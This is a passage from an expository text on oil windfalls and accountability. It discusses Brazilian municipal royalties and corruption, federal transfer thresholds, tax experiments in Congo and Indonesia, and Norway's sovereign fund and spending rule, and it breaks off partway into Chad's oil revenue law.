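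The towns do almost nothing to earn this money. The rigs are far out at sea, and ships and helicopters supply them from a few large ports, so a town can become rich because of the angle of its coastline even if none of its residents work in oil. Monteiro and Ferraz (2011), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, found that offshore output had no detectable effect on the number of private firms or private employees in coastal towns.

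A 1997 law raised the oil royalty rate from 5 to 10 percent and tied payments to the world oil price, and production then more than doubled. Adjusted for inflation, royalties to municipalities rose from 167 million reais in 1997 to 4.7 billion in 2008.

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, checked whether the towns that later had oil were already different in 1970, before nearly all the offshore discoveries. Once they adjusted for location, later oil output was unrelated to schooling, literacy, electricity or sewers in 1970. The only difference was slightly lower output per head in the future oil towns. Small-town mayors also probably could not have influenced where Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, drilled. Monteiro and Ferraz found that discoveries were no more likely where the mayor's party belonged to the governing coalition in the capital.

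Royalties depend on population and the location of pipelines and terminals as well as on geography. The researchers therefore use offshore oil as an instrument. They use a town's share of offshore oil to predict its revenue, and then relate only the predicted revenue to schools, jobs or elections.

### Reported spending and measured services

Caselli and Michaels compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 coastal areas that had no oil. Each area consists of one or more municipalities grouped by their boundaries around 1970, so later municipal splits do not distort the comparison. The table compares the spending local governments reported in 2000 with census data and administrative records.

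| Area of spending | Reported spending from each extra real of oil revenue | What other records show |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban development | 18 centavos | More garbage collection, but no clear gain in housing, water or electricity, and more people in slums |
| Education | 14 centavos | No clear gain in 2000, but more teachers and classrooms by 2005 |
| Transport | 13 centavos | Slightly fewer paved municipal roads |
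| Health | 10 centavos | No clear gain in hospitals or clinics |
| Payments to households | 5 centavos | No increase in the payments that households received |

The gain in education was small. An extra million reais of revenue in 2000 was associated with about three more teachers and two more classrooms in 2005, and even this result disappeared when Caselli and Michaels looked at changes over time instead of levels.

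Average household income did not detectably rise either, though in the poorest fifth of households it rose by about 10 centavos for each extra real of revenue per head. If the towns had divided the money equally among residents, as Alaska does with part of its oil income, every group would have gained a whole real.

Caselli and Michaels considered several innocent explanations. Building projects take time, but towns can hire teachers quickly, and the oil towns had been receiving extra money for years. State and federal governments did not generally cut their own services in these towns, and too few newcomers arrived to dilute the benefits. Caselli and Michaels infer that mayors and their associates diverted most of the money to enrich themselves or buy support.

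The evidence for theft is circumstantial. In March 2008, many senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the town with the most oil, were accused of diverting the equivalent of 140 million dollars. The working paper, Caselli and Michaels (2009), found more allegations of illegal activity by mayors where oil output was very large, although police and journalists may watch rich towns more closely. Without the two areas with the most oil per head, the main estimates change little but become far less precise.

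### Jobs and reelection

Monteiro and Ferraz followed 157 coastal municipalities from 1997 to 2008, after dropping two extreme cases. For each additional 1,000 reais per resident in royalties, a town employed about seven more people per 1,000 residents. Almost all of these added employees lacked tenure, because the law does not let towns use royalties to hire permanent staff. The towns hired more people in schools and health services, but school enrollment, dropout rates and the number of clinics did not detectably improve.

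Voters rewarded the mayors at first. In the 2000 election, a rise of one standard deviation in royalties increased a mayor's chance of reelection by 16 percentage points, an increase of about a third. The 2004 results are harder to interpret because term limits left only 24 oil-rich towns with a mayor who could run again, but royalties still helped the mayor's party. By 2008, there was no clear effect.

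Monteiro and Ferraz think voters initially took the new jobs as a sign of a capable mayor because they did not know how much oil money had arrived, and became less impressed when they found out. Caselli and Michaels cite a May 2004 survey in Campos in which 66 percent of respondents underestimated the town's monthly oil income and only 15 percent overestimated it. Monteiro and Ferraz also found that mayors had more trouble winning reelection in 2008 in towns with local media.

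If this explanation is right, elections and information can limit the political benefits of oil money within about a decade, without higher taxes. But municipal hiring had also stopped growing by 2008. Mayors may have lost their advantage because they had no new jobs to offer, and state auditors may have caused the hiring slowdown. In 2008, royalties did not increase employment in towns where the auditors had recently checked for irregular hiring.

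A newer and larger study, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu's *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (2026), reaches a less hopeful conclusion. It followed 939 municipalities through four elections between 2000 and 2012 and found that royalties helped incumbents only in towns that had collected little tax in 2000 relative to the size of their economies. Where tax collection was one standard deviation below average, a rise of one standard deviation in royalties increased the chance of reelection by about 6.5 percentage points, compared with an average reelection rate of 30 percent. Royalties had no clear effect where tax collection was one standard deviation above average.

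Unlike Monteiro and Ferraz, Bhavnani and colleagues do not find that the effect faded over time, perhaps because they measure royalties in logarithms, so that a rise from 1 to 10 reais counts as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000. Their results therefore reflect the many towns that received modest sums, while Monteiro and Ferraz's depend more on the few that became rich.

In the towns that collected little tax, royalties went into administration and municipal jobs, and more people voted. Health and education spending did not respond to royalties differently in these towns than in others. Bhavnani and colleagues conclude that mayors traded jobs and favors for votes. They see tax collection as a sign of strong institutions, such as auditors and councils that can catch a dishonest mayor, and they got a similar result when they measured institutions by the number of citizens' councils instead.

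The finding also fits the older idea that taxpayers watch the government. But towns that collect more tax also tend to be richer, and using output per head instead of taxes gives similar but less precise results. We can't tell from the study whether auditors, taxpayers or general prosperity protected these towns.

### Federal transfers and the population thresholds

Like oil money, federal transfers are income that Brazilian towns receive without taxing anyone. They are the towns' largest source of revenue, and the main transfer rises with population in steps. The first seven steps are at 10,189, 13,585, 16,981, 23,773, 30,565, 37,357 and 44,149 inhabitants. A town of 10,200 people is entitled to noticeably more money than a town of 10,150 in the same state, although the two should otherwise be alike. Comparing towns just above and just below each step therefore shows what the extra money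 does.

Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013) used these steps in *The Political Resource Curse*, which has the same title as the study by Wiens, Poast and Clark. Some towns received more or less than the rules prescribed for their population, so the researchers used the prescribed amount as an instrument for the amount each town received.

Brollo and colleagues measured corruption with federal audits. Since 2003, the Brazilian government has chosen towns by public lottery and sent auditors to examine their books. The sample includes 1,202 audits, and a separate sample covers 2,877 elections in which the mayor was running for reelection. The estimates below come from the June 2012 version of their paper.

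| Outcome | Average | Effect of 10 percent more transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors found any violation, including possible mismanagement | 79% | 4.7 points higher |
| Auditors found a severe violation | 46% | 7.3 points higher |
| Challengers with a college degree | 44% | 2.7 points lower |
| Mayor won reelection | 59% | 4 points higher |

Mayors in towns with more money were therefore more corrupt and also more likely to win. Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which the services that voters receive are

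g = θ(τ − r)

where τ is the budget, r is what the mayor steals and θ is his competence. Voters see the services but not the theft. Suppose they expect a mayor to steal 1 million from a budget of 10 million, and he steals 2 million. Services fall from 9θ to 8θ, and voters conclude that he is 11 percent less competent than he is. If the budget is 20 million, the same extra theft lowers services from 19θ to 18θ, and he looks only 5 percent less competent. A larger budget thus makes each stolen million less costly at the next election.

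The model also predicts that a larger budget will attract worse challengers. Brollo and colleagues assume that educated people have more to lose if auditors catch them stealing, so a larger budget makes office more attractive mainly to the less educated. The mayor then faces weaker opponents and can steal more and still win reelection.

The evidence on candidates is mixed. Neither Monteiro and Ferraz nor Bhavnani and colleagues found that oil royalties reduced challengers' education, though education may be a poor measure of honesty. *The Effects of Oil Windfalls on Political Corruption* (2020) develops a different model, in which corrupt candidates choose to enter politics when royalties are high, producing cycles of corruption and reelection.

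A windfall can pay for useful services even if it also encourages corruption. Brollo and colleagues cite research by Stephan Litschig, who used the same population steps to study transfers in the 1980s and found that larger transfers increased spending on schools and improved literacy.

In this model voters know exactly how large the budget is, whereas Monteiro and Ferraz's explanation requires them not to know. Publishing royalty figures would therefore help with the problem Monteiro and Ferraz describe but not with the one in the model, where voters would need information about theft. The calculation would be the same if the 20 million came from local taxes, so the argument is about large budgets in general. The results do not show that taxpayers would have been more vigilant.

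None of this research on Brazil tests what happens when taxes disappear. Local taxes provide only about 6 percent of revenue in towns below 50,000 people, and Monteiro and Ferraz found that oil towns did not collect less tax. Their mayors resemble the ruler in the earlier budget illustration who gains oil and leaves the tax rate unchanged.

### Comparing tax money with oil money in Colombia

Luis Martínez's *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2023) directly compares property taxes and oil royalties in Colombian municipalities. Property tax revenue increases when officials update the land registry, because owners then pay tax on higher values. Oil royalties increase when the world oil price rises. Martínez used these changes to estimate what a municipality does with more revenue from each source.

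More tax revenue improved local education, health and water services, while the same increase in royalties did much less. Royalties also made the authorities more likely to discipline the mayor for misconduct. We would expect this if people watch their own money more closely than oil money.

Martínez's study was not randomized, and a municipality that updates its registry may be improving its administration in other ways. Part of the difference may also come from information, because homeowners can learn from a higher tax bill that the mayor has more to spend, while residents get no similar notice when the oil price rises.

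### Experiments with taxes and messages

The most direct test took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel worked with the provincial government as it introduced door-to-door collection of a property tax. They randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods the collectors would visit. Most residents had never paid a formal tax.

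In the neighborhoods that collectors visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid the tax, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. Weigel found that residents of the taxed neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, more likely to attend public meetings with the government or submit written evaluations of its work. The increase is meaningful because taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

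Payment alone probably does not explain the result, because so few people paid. If only those who paid had responded, their participation would have had to rise by more than 40 points to produce an average increase of 5. The campaign probably also affected people who refused to pay. Residents of taxed neighborhoods came to believe that the government had more revenue and a greater responsibility to provide services.

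Laura Paler had earlier tested the effect of information without collecting any tax. *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) describes an information campaign with 1,863 people in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java. Paler randomly assigned participants to learn about either the district's income from windfalls or taxes, then measured whether they monitored the budget and took political action against the incumbent. Those who heard about taxes did more of both. Her results also suggest the gap narrows when people learn how the district spends its money.

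Experiments in Ghana and Uganda did not find this difference. Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and colleagues varied whether people heard that public money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and measured their willingness to hold the government to account (*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes in Ghana and Uganda*, 2019). In *Owning It* (2022), de la Cuesta, Milner, Lucy Martin and Daniel Nielson argue that what matters is whether people feel the money belongs to them, which they can feel about oil and aid as well as taxes.

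These results conflict less than they seem to. Reading about a tax is a weak substitute for paying one, so an experiment that uses only messages could miss an effect of real taxation. People in Ghana and Uganda may also have already regarded oil as national property, in which case a message about taxes would make little difference. But in Indonesia a message was enough to have an effect, and the reasons for the difference between countries remain uncertain.

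### Whether taxation itself matters

The Kananga experiment is the best evidence that taxation makes people demand more from a government, but the tax campaign combined several things. Officials visited people's homes, asked them for money and told them that the government intended to raise revenue. To separate the effects of these, researchers could send officials to register households in some neighborhoods and explain how much the government earns from oil and what it owes residents, without asking for any tax. If participation rose as much as it did under the tax campaign, ownership and information would be enough to produce the increase without taxation.

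Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable to think that ownership and information can produce much of the effect that taxation has on people's demands. The results from Ghana and Uganda point that way. Brazilian mayors also lost their advantage as voters learned more about the royalties, which supports the same conclusion if the learning caused the loss. The Colombian results suggest that taxes have some additional effect on services, although this evidence is not experimental.

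Tax bargaining requires citizens to demand more from a government, for example by attending a meeting, and the government to concede something, such as a clinic or a vote. Weigel and Paler measured what citizens did within a fairly short time, so neither study could show whether a government would give up power over several decades. The experiments also did not test the threat to stop paying taxes. People may feel as strongly that oil belongs to them as that their tax money does, but they usually have no way to withhold the oil.

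Citizens in Brazil have another kind of leverage, because residents who learn that their mayor has wasted the royalties can vote for somebody else, even if they pay hardly any local tax. A mayor has no army, cannot cancel an election and has to let federal auditors see the books. Kuwaitis could never vote out their emir, however much they knew about the oil revenue. Brazil's federal government could also overrule the mayors. In 2013 it passed a law that directs oil royalties to education and health, which Bhavnani and colleagues say effectively ended the mayors' control over how they were spent.

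## Norway's oil fund and the democracy that came before it

Federal auditors could check a Brazilian mayor who received oil royalties, but only a national government's own officials, courts and voters can restrain it. Norway is the usual example of a country where they have. In May 2026 the government expected to earn 721 billion kroner (78.7 billion dollars) from oil and gas that year, according to MarineLink's *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026). That is about 14,000 dollars for each of the country's 5.6 million inhabitants, several times what the shah of Iran had per person at his peak, even after adjusting for inflation. Yet Norway has stayed a democracy with high taxes, and it has saved enough to own the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

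### What Norway had before 1969

Phillips Petroleum found the first large Norwegian oilfield, Ekofisk, in late 1969. Norway's elected parliament, the Storting, dated from 1814, and cabinets had depended on its support since 1884. All men had gained the vote in 1898 and women in 1913. By the time of the discovery, several parties competed for office, and professional civil servants worked for whichever of them won.

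Workers were well organized too. Cappelen, Fagerberg and colleagues report in *The Decline of Social Democratic State Capitalism in Norway* that trade union membership grew from 84,000 in 1922 to 357,000 just before the Second World War, or about one in eight inhabitants. Labour Party membership more than doubled between 1930 and 1938, to 170,000, mostly because whole unions joined. In 1935 the unions and employers signed a national agreement that ruled out strikes while a wage contract was in force. Norwegian workers therefore had a party, a bargaining system and the ability to stop the economy more than 30 years before Norway found oil.

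Before the discovery of oil, Norwegians had also argued about who should profit from a natural resource. In the early twentieth century, parliament required many private investors in hydroelectric power to hand their dams and plants to the state, without compensation, when their concessions ended. The state also taxed nearly everyone. It introduced a value-added tax in January 1970, weeks after the Ekofisk discovery, while Saudi Arabia did not introduce one until 2018.

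VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* argues that Norway differs from exporters such as Iran, Libya and Nigeria because it was a full democracy long before it had oil. Its reasoning is that democratic politicians are less likely than dictators to seize resources to strengthen their hold on power. Benjamin Smith similarly thinks autocrats last longer if they had to win allies and build a party before the oil money came.

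### How oil income reaches the fund

Norway collects oil income through taxes and ownership. Oil companies pay 78 percent tax on their profits, including the ordinary company tax and a special petroleum tax. The state also owns direct shares in many fields and two-thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company. If a field makes a profit of 100 and the state owns 30 percent of it, the state receives 30 as an owner and 78 percent of the other 70 in tax, for a total of almost 85.

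Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) gives the flows expected for 2026.

| 2026 | Billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Taxes on oil and gas companies | 397.4 |
| Other petroleum income, mostly from ownership | 323.7 |
| State spending on petroleum activities | −35.5 |
| Paid into the fund | 685.6 |
| Transferred from the fund to the budget | −466.4 |
| Net addition to the fund | 219.1 |

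Parliament passed the law creating the fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. All the state's net petroleum income goes into the fund by law, and money can leave only as a transfer to the state budget that parliament has approved. Ministers therefore have to seek oil money through the same annual budget as tax money. The finance ministry sets the investment rules, and Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the portfolio.

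The bank may invest only abroad, partly for economic reasons. If the government spent a large oil income at home as it arrived, it would drive up wages and the exchange rate, and other exporters would lose business. The restriction also prevents any party from using the fund to rescue a factory in a marginal district or buy into a supporter's company. At the end of September 2026 the fund had 72.1 percent of its money in shares and 25.8 percent in bonds and similar investments, according to Kommersant's *Суверенный инвестфонд Норвегии понес квартальный убыток €26,5 млрд*. A separate, much smaller state fund, worth about 417 billion kroner at the start of the year, invests mainly in Norway.

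### The 3 percent guide

In 2001 Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg's government introduced a fiscal rule that withdrawals from the fund should, over time, equal its expected return after inflation, so that later generations inherit the same real value. The government estimated that return at 4 percent a year. A later government lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017, starting with the 2018 budget. Grytten and Hunnes (2021), in *Ethics, resource rent, environment and petroleum policy*, note that 3 percent is significantly less than the fund has earned historically.

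The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). At that value,

0.03 × 22,014 billion = 660 billion kroner a year,

or about 118,000 kroner per inhabitant. The old guide of 4 percent would allow 881 billion. The difference of 220 billion is about a seventh of what the state collects in taxes from the rest of the economy, so politicians gave up a great deal of potential spending when they changed a single digit.

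The 3 percent figure is a long-run average, though news reports often describe it as a yearly maximum, as Report's *Норвегия планирует использовать почти $64 млрд из нефтефонда в рамках госбюджета-2027* (2026) does. The government may spend more in a recession, and if the fund loses value it may cut withdrawals gradually over several years, so it has to stay below 3 percent in ordinary times. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* puts the right level for a normal year at about 2.7 percent. For example, three normal years at 2.7 percent and a crisis year at 3.9 would average exactly 3.

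| Budget | Withdrawal, billion kroner | Share of the fund | Share of state spending outside petroleum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, accounts | 412 | 2.6% | 22% |
| 2025, accounts | 511 | 2.6% | 25% |
| 2026, revised budget | 579 | 2.7% | 26% |
| 2027, government proposal | 608 | 2.7% | 26–27% (estimate) |

The 2027 withdrawal figure comes from *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen* (Solsvik and Wagner, 2026). The last share assumes that other spending grows by 4 to 6 percent. Solsvik and Wagner also give a slightly higher figure for 2026, 583.4 billion, which is close to the 584 billion that parliament first adopted.

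These withdrawals are larger than the sums that leave the fund, because the rule uses an adjusted figure. The ministry starts with the gap between spending and non-oil income, then removes the effects of the business cycle and one-off events. The adjustment is unusually large in 2026 because a change in how employers pass on their workers' income tax brings forward tens of billions of kroner. As a result, the budget needs only 466 billion in cash from the fund. If the rule used the cash figure, the government could spend this temporary tax income as if it would recur every year.

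The war with Iran in 2026 tested the rule by raising energy prices, which increased the government's forecast of petroleum revenue by 164 billion kroner between October 2025 and May 2026. In its May budget, the government still lowered its planned withdrawal from the fund by 5 billion. By saving the extra 164 billion and withdrawing 3 percent a year, it can spend about 5 billion more every year instead of 164 billion once. Saudi Arabia also earned more from oil in the first half of 2026, but it raised spending and ran a much larger deficit than planned.

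A fall in share prices would be a harder test. The fund dropped from above 20,000 billion kroner in February 2025 to just under 18,000 billion in April, but recovered within months. If it lost 30 percent of its September 2026 value and did not recover, 3 percent of the fund would be 462 billion, and the proposed withdrawal for 2027 would be almost 4 percent of the fund. To return to the 3 percent guide, the government would have to find about 146 billion kroner a year, equal to 9 percent of the taxes it collects outside petroleum. Stoltenberg has warned that share markets could take many years to recover from a crisis like that of 1973, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norweski rząd chce zmieniać budżet. Gdzie znalazł środki na nowelizację?*.

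### Why parties keep a rule they could repeal

No court would stop a majority in Norway's parliament from spending 6 percent of the fund, because the spending guide isn't in the constitution and parliament could change the fund's law by an ordinary vote. Governments have exceeded the guide at times, such as in the early 2000s and during the pandemic in 2020, but they have returned to it. Written rules have failed elsewhere, as in Chad, so something besides the wording must explain why Norwegian governments keep returning to theirs.

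Anyone can see when a government withdraws more than the guide allows. The finance ministry publishes each year's withdrawal as a share of the fund, the economy and state spending, and the central bank publishes the fund's value and lists every company the fund invests in. Journalists can report the withdrawal as a simple percentage. In the Brazilian town of Campos, by contrast, most residents underestimated how much oil money their mayor had.

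The parties also have reason to hold each other to the guide. Norwegian governments change often, and many lack a majority, so a party that overspends in office can expect its rivals to do the same when they govern. Both sides have backed the rule. Labour introduced it in 2001, and a Conservative-led coalition lowered the guide in 2017. That coalition's finance minister came from the right-wing Progress Party, which had opposed the original rule.

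The negotiations over the 2027 budget show how small the disputes about the total withdrawal have become. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Labour and three smaller parties agreed to withdraw 7.4 billion kroner more than the government had proposed. The increase is 1.2 percent of the withdrawal. By comparison, the gap between the proposal and 3 percent of the fund's September value is about 52 billion kroner. The parties also paid for hospitals, dental care and cheaper public transport by halving a planned cut in social security contributions, which left income tax revenue almost 2.5 billion kroner higher than planned.

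The agreement still lacked a majority on November 30. Teige (2026), in *Norway's Budget Deal Lacks a Majority*, counts 80 of 169 seats for the four parties and reports that the eight Green members were holding out for stronger climate measures. *Climate issues stall state budget pact* (Norway's News in English, 2026) quotes the opposition's first complaints, which were about "chaos" (the Conservatives), too little tax relief (the Progress Party), and higher taxes and emissions (the Liberals).

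Voters have their own reasons to care, because most work and pay tax. Taxes from the mainland economy (everything except oil, gas and shipping) should bring in 1,566 billion kroner in 2026 and cover about 71 percent of spending outside petroleum. Unlike Alaska, Norway pays its residents no dividend, so the fund benefits them only through public services and lower taxes. Overspending can also cost them money quickly, because most Norwegians with mortgages pay a variable interest rate and the central bank raises rates when high demand feeds inflation.

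The rule helps to keep Norwegians paying taxes. If the government had spent all of its net petroleum income and another 3 percent of the fund in 2026, it would have had 1,323 billion kroner, enough to cover 60 percent of spending outside petroleum, and could have cut mainland taxes by almost half. Inflation would probably have prevented this in practice, but a government with no rule and enough imported goods and workers could replace much of its tax revenue with oil money, as the Gulf states did. Under the rule, petroleum provides only about 29 percent of Norway's state revenue, compared with more than 80 percent in Kuwait, even though Norway's oil income per head is very high.

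No Norwegian government has yet had to make large, lasting cuts to stay within the guide, so experience has not shown whether one would. The fund has more than doubled since the start of 2020, mostly because share prices rose, and governments have therefore been able to increase withdrawals nearly every year without breaking the guide.

### Institutions and the resource curse

Norway is also an example in a broader theory about when natural resources do harm. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, argue that resources slow a country's growth only if its institutions reward people for seizing income instead of producing it. They call such institutions "grabber friendly" and those that reward production "producer friendly". Under grabber-friendly institutions, a talented person can earn more from bribes or connections at the oil ministry than from running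 a factory.

Their model has a fixed number of entrepreneurs, each of whom either produces or grabs. The quality of institutions is λ, the oil rent that each producer receives divided by the rent that each grabber receives. If λ is 0, grabbers take all the rent, and if it is 1, grabbing brings no advantage. Everyone chooses to produce if λ is at least

λ* = R / (R + P)

where R is the total rent and P is the profit from production when all entrepreneurs produce. With profits of 300 and a rent of 100, the threshold is 0.25. If the rent rises to 300, it is 0.5. A country with λ of 0.4 would therefore handle the smaller rent well and fail with the larger one.

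Above the threshold, an extra krone of rent adds a krone to national income, but below it, more rent makes the country poorer by drawing entrepreneurs out of production. Modern firms in the model buy from and sell to one another's workers, so each entrepreneur who leaves shrinks the market for those who remain. Income from production then falls by more than the new rent adds.

Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 42 countries whose resource exports exceeded 10 percent of GDP, using growth from 1965 to 1990. In the half with worse institutions, an extra 10 percentage points of GDP in resource exports went with growth about 0.85 percentage points a year slower. In the half with better institutions, which included Norway, the difference was 0.09 points and could easily be due to chance. They report that the pattern held after they controlled for other influences on growth.

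This is good evidence that institutions affect what resources do to an economy, but weak evidence about democracy. The measure of institutions covers factors such as the rule of law, corruption and the quality of the bureaucracy. The half of the sample that scored better included Gabon, Cameroon and Tunisia, which were autocracies for all or nearly all of the period. It also included Venezuela, which Mehlum and colleagues themselves name as a country whose institutions invited grabbing. The growth data end six years before Norway's fund received any money, so the fund played no part in Norway's early success with oil. The fund may be more a product of good institutions than a cause of good results.

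In a companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) consider whether resources can make weak institutions worse. If so, a country with bad institutions would suffer twice, because entrepreneurs would turn to grabbing and the rules that might have stopped them would decay. The theory would also predict that the gap between countries like Norway and countries like Nigeria widens over time, even if they started fairly close together.

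### What one favorable case can prove

Norway differed from most oil exporters in many ways. It had old democratic institutions, strong unions, an honest civil service, a broad tax base and experience with hydroelectric rents. It was also at peace, belonged to NATO and found its oil offshore, where no local warlord could capture it. Norway discovered oil just before producer governments won better terms from the oil companies in the 1970s, so it could demand a large share from the start. We can't tell from one country which of these many possible causes were necessary.

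Pacific Standard's *How Farouk al Kasim Saved Norway From Its Oil* offers a more personal explanation. It credits an Iraqi-born executive who had seen oil fail to benefit the people of his own country and insisted that Norway do things differently. Good advice surely helped, but experts have advised many oil governments, and somebody in Norway had to be willing and able to follow the advice. Al Kasim's influence probably supplements the argument about institutions.

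Britain also had North Sea oil, an old democracy and a professional civil service. It stayed democratic, but it spent its oil revenue as it came in and created no national fund. The two cases suggest that established democracy may be enough to keep oil from undermining elections, but not enough to make a government save the money. Norway may have saved because its oil income per person was much larger, which made spending it all at home obviously harmful, or because its parties were willing to follow the same rule for using it.

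The larger statistical studies also found little sign that oil endangers established democracies, but hardly any of the democracies they covered had stopped relying on taxpayers. Norway is therefore strong evidence that a democracy can safely receive a huge oil income while it still taxes and employs its citizens. It is much weaker evidence that a democracy would be safe if it no longer needed to do either.

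### Taxes, productivity and work

Many Norwegians now worry that the fund is making the country careless. The economist Martin Bech Holte argued in a bestselling 2025 book, *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The country that became too rich"), that easy money has let politicians pay for poor projects and neglect productivity. Norsk Industri, the federation of manufacturing companies, called for responsible spending and clear priorities when planned withdrawals from the fund for 2026 reached 13.1 percent of the mainland economy's trend output.

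The budget figures partly support this side. Between the 2024 accounts and the revised 2026 budget, spending outside petroleum rose by 15 percent. Mainland tax revenue rose by 12 percent, but without a one-off gain from collecting income tax earlier, it would have risen by only about 5 percent, slightly less than inflation. Withdrawals from the fund rose by 40 percent and covered most of the gap. A government with no fund would have had to raise taxes, borrow or spend less.

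A rule set as a percentage of the fund does little to prevent this when markets are rising. If the fund grows by 10 percent in a year, withdrawals can also grow by 10 percent, whether or not the country needs more public spending. Exchange rates also affect how much the government can withdraw, because the fund holds foreign assets but the budget is in kroner. In the third quarter of 2026, the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner, although its investments lost only 0.5 percent. Most of the fall probably came from a stronger krone. The fall reduced what the government could spend under the guide by 20 billion kroner a year.

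Some of the new spending was for emergencies. Norway set aside 85 billion kroner for Ukraine in 2026, which could account for up to 30 percent of the increase since 2024. Other spending looks more like the easy choices that critics describe. The state expected to spend 21.5 billion kroner on electricity support for households in 2026, including support for holiday homes, and in March parliament cut fuel taxes at a cost of 5.5 billion that year. But in May the government proposed abandoning a ship tunnel project on the west coast, which would save 8.6 billion over time.

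The Norwegian government (2025) argues that its policies have kept unemployment low and employment high, and the evidence favors its view. Registered unemployment was expected to stay at 2.1 percent in 2026, below its historical average, and the number of people with jobs was still growing. Sick leave is among the highest in Europe, but the fund is unlikely to be the main cause, because Norwegian employees have received full pay when sick since 1978, long before the fund existed.

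Productivity is harder to judge. In May 2026 the finance ministry forecast that the mainland economy would grow by 1.7 percent that year and employment by 0.6 percent, so output per worker would rise by about 1.1 percent. By October it had lowered the growth forecast to 1.1 percent. If employment still grew by 0.6 percent, output per worker would rise by only about half a percent. That growth is weak, but one year affected by war and high interest rates is little evidence of the fund's effect, and productivity has also grown slowly in European countries without oil.

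There is fair evidence that the fund has weakened the link between spending and taxes, but little sign so far that it has made Norwegians work less. Its effect on productivity remains uncertain. Researchers would learn more by checking whether tax cuts and poor projects became more common soon after the fund rose for reasons unrelated to Norway, such as an American share boom.

### Pressure on the fund's ethical rules

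Parliament set ethical criteria for the fund in 2004. These criteria ban investment in companies that make certain weapons, including nuclear ones, or that contribute to serious violations of human rights. An independent Council on Ethics examines companies and recommends exclusions, and the central bank decides. In the summer of 2025 the fund sold its shares in several Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, an American manufacturer whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to demolish Palestinian property.

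The American government criticized the sale. A few weeks later, in November 2025, the Norwegian parliament suspended ethical divestment while a commission reviewed the rules, according to HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*. Labour passed the suspension with support from the right. Forbes' *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine* reports that the leader of the Socialist Left accused Stoltenberg of undermining guidelines he had helped to write.

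Stoltenberg said the existing rules might have forced the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for Israel, according to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*. More than half of the fund's assets are in the United States, and ten technology companies make up over 20 percent of its shares. Selling the largest of them would have left the fund much less diversified and could have angered the American government, which Norway relies on for its defense.

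On October 15, 2026, the commission recommended letting the fund invest in companies from allied countries that make nuclear weapons, such as Lockheed Martin and Airbus. Fouche and Wagner (2026), in *Norwegen erwägt Ende des Investment-Banns für Rüstungskonzerne*, report that the Council on Ethics would only supply analysis, while the central bank would decide whether to sell and publish its reasons. The commission also wanted to drop the test of whether buyers use a company's weapons in violation of humanitarian law, according to Blueconomy's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano pronto a investire nelle armi nucleari*. Left-wing parties and the Norwegian Red Cross objected, and the head of the council threatened to resign if the changes went through (ABC Color, *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza*, 2026). Parliament will probably vote on the changes in mid-2027,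 according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*, and observers expect them to pass.

The ethical rules were about as old and well known as the spending guide, yet a majority quickly suspended them once keeping them became expensive. This supports the view that the spending guide survives because most parties still want it, not because Norwegian rules are hard to change. The dispute also shows a drawback of investing only abroad. Investing abroad keeps the money away from politicians at home, but it gives foreign governments some influence over the fund, since they could restrict or freeze its assets in their countries, as they did with Libya's in 2011.

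## Chad's oil revenue law and the limits of rules on rulers

Norway's parties keep a fiscal rule that any majority could repeal, mainly because most of them want it. In Chad, outsiders tried to hold President Idriss Déby, an autocrat who had ruled since the early 1990s, to a rule that he might not want. In 1999, as part of a deal with the World Bank, his government passed a law that reserved most of its future oil income for development and for later generations. The government rewrote the law little more than two years after the first oil exports, and the Bank withdrew in 2008.

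### The bargain behind the pipeline

Chad had about 8.5 million people in 2000, and income per head was about a dollar a day. Geologists had known about its oil for decades, but the country is landlocked, and exporting the oil required a 1,070-kilometer pipeline to the port of Kribi in Cameroon, as Gould and Winters describe in *Petroleum blues*. A consortium led by ExxonMobil was prepared to build it, but the companies and their banks insisted that an international development lender take part, hoping this would make Chad's government honor its contracts. In theory, as *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation* explains, a government will hesitate to cheat investors if it could lose future World Bank loans by doing so.

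The most detailed account of the project is *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group. The Bank and its affiliates contributed $338 million, only about 9 percent of the expected cost of $3.7 billion. But the other investors would not go ahead without the Bank, so it could set conditions for Chad. The main condition was the revenue law, which Bank staff and consultants largely designed.

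The law divided oil royalties and oil dividends by slightly different formulas. Ten percent of each went to a Future Generations Fund before the rest was divided. Of every $100 in royalties, $10 went to the fund. Of the remaining $90, 5 percent ($4.50) went to the oil-producing region and 80 percent ($72) went to "priority sectors" such as health and education.

| Destination | From $100 of royalties | From $100 of dividends |
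|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Fund | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Priority sectors | $72.00 | $76.50 |
| Oil-producing region | $4.50 | none |
| General budget | $13.50 | $13.50 |

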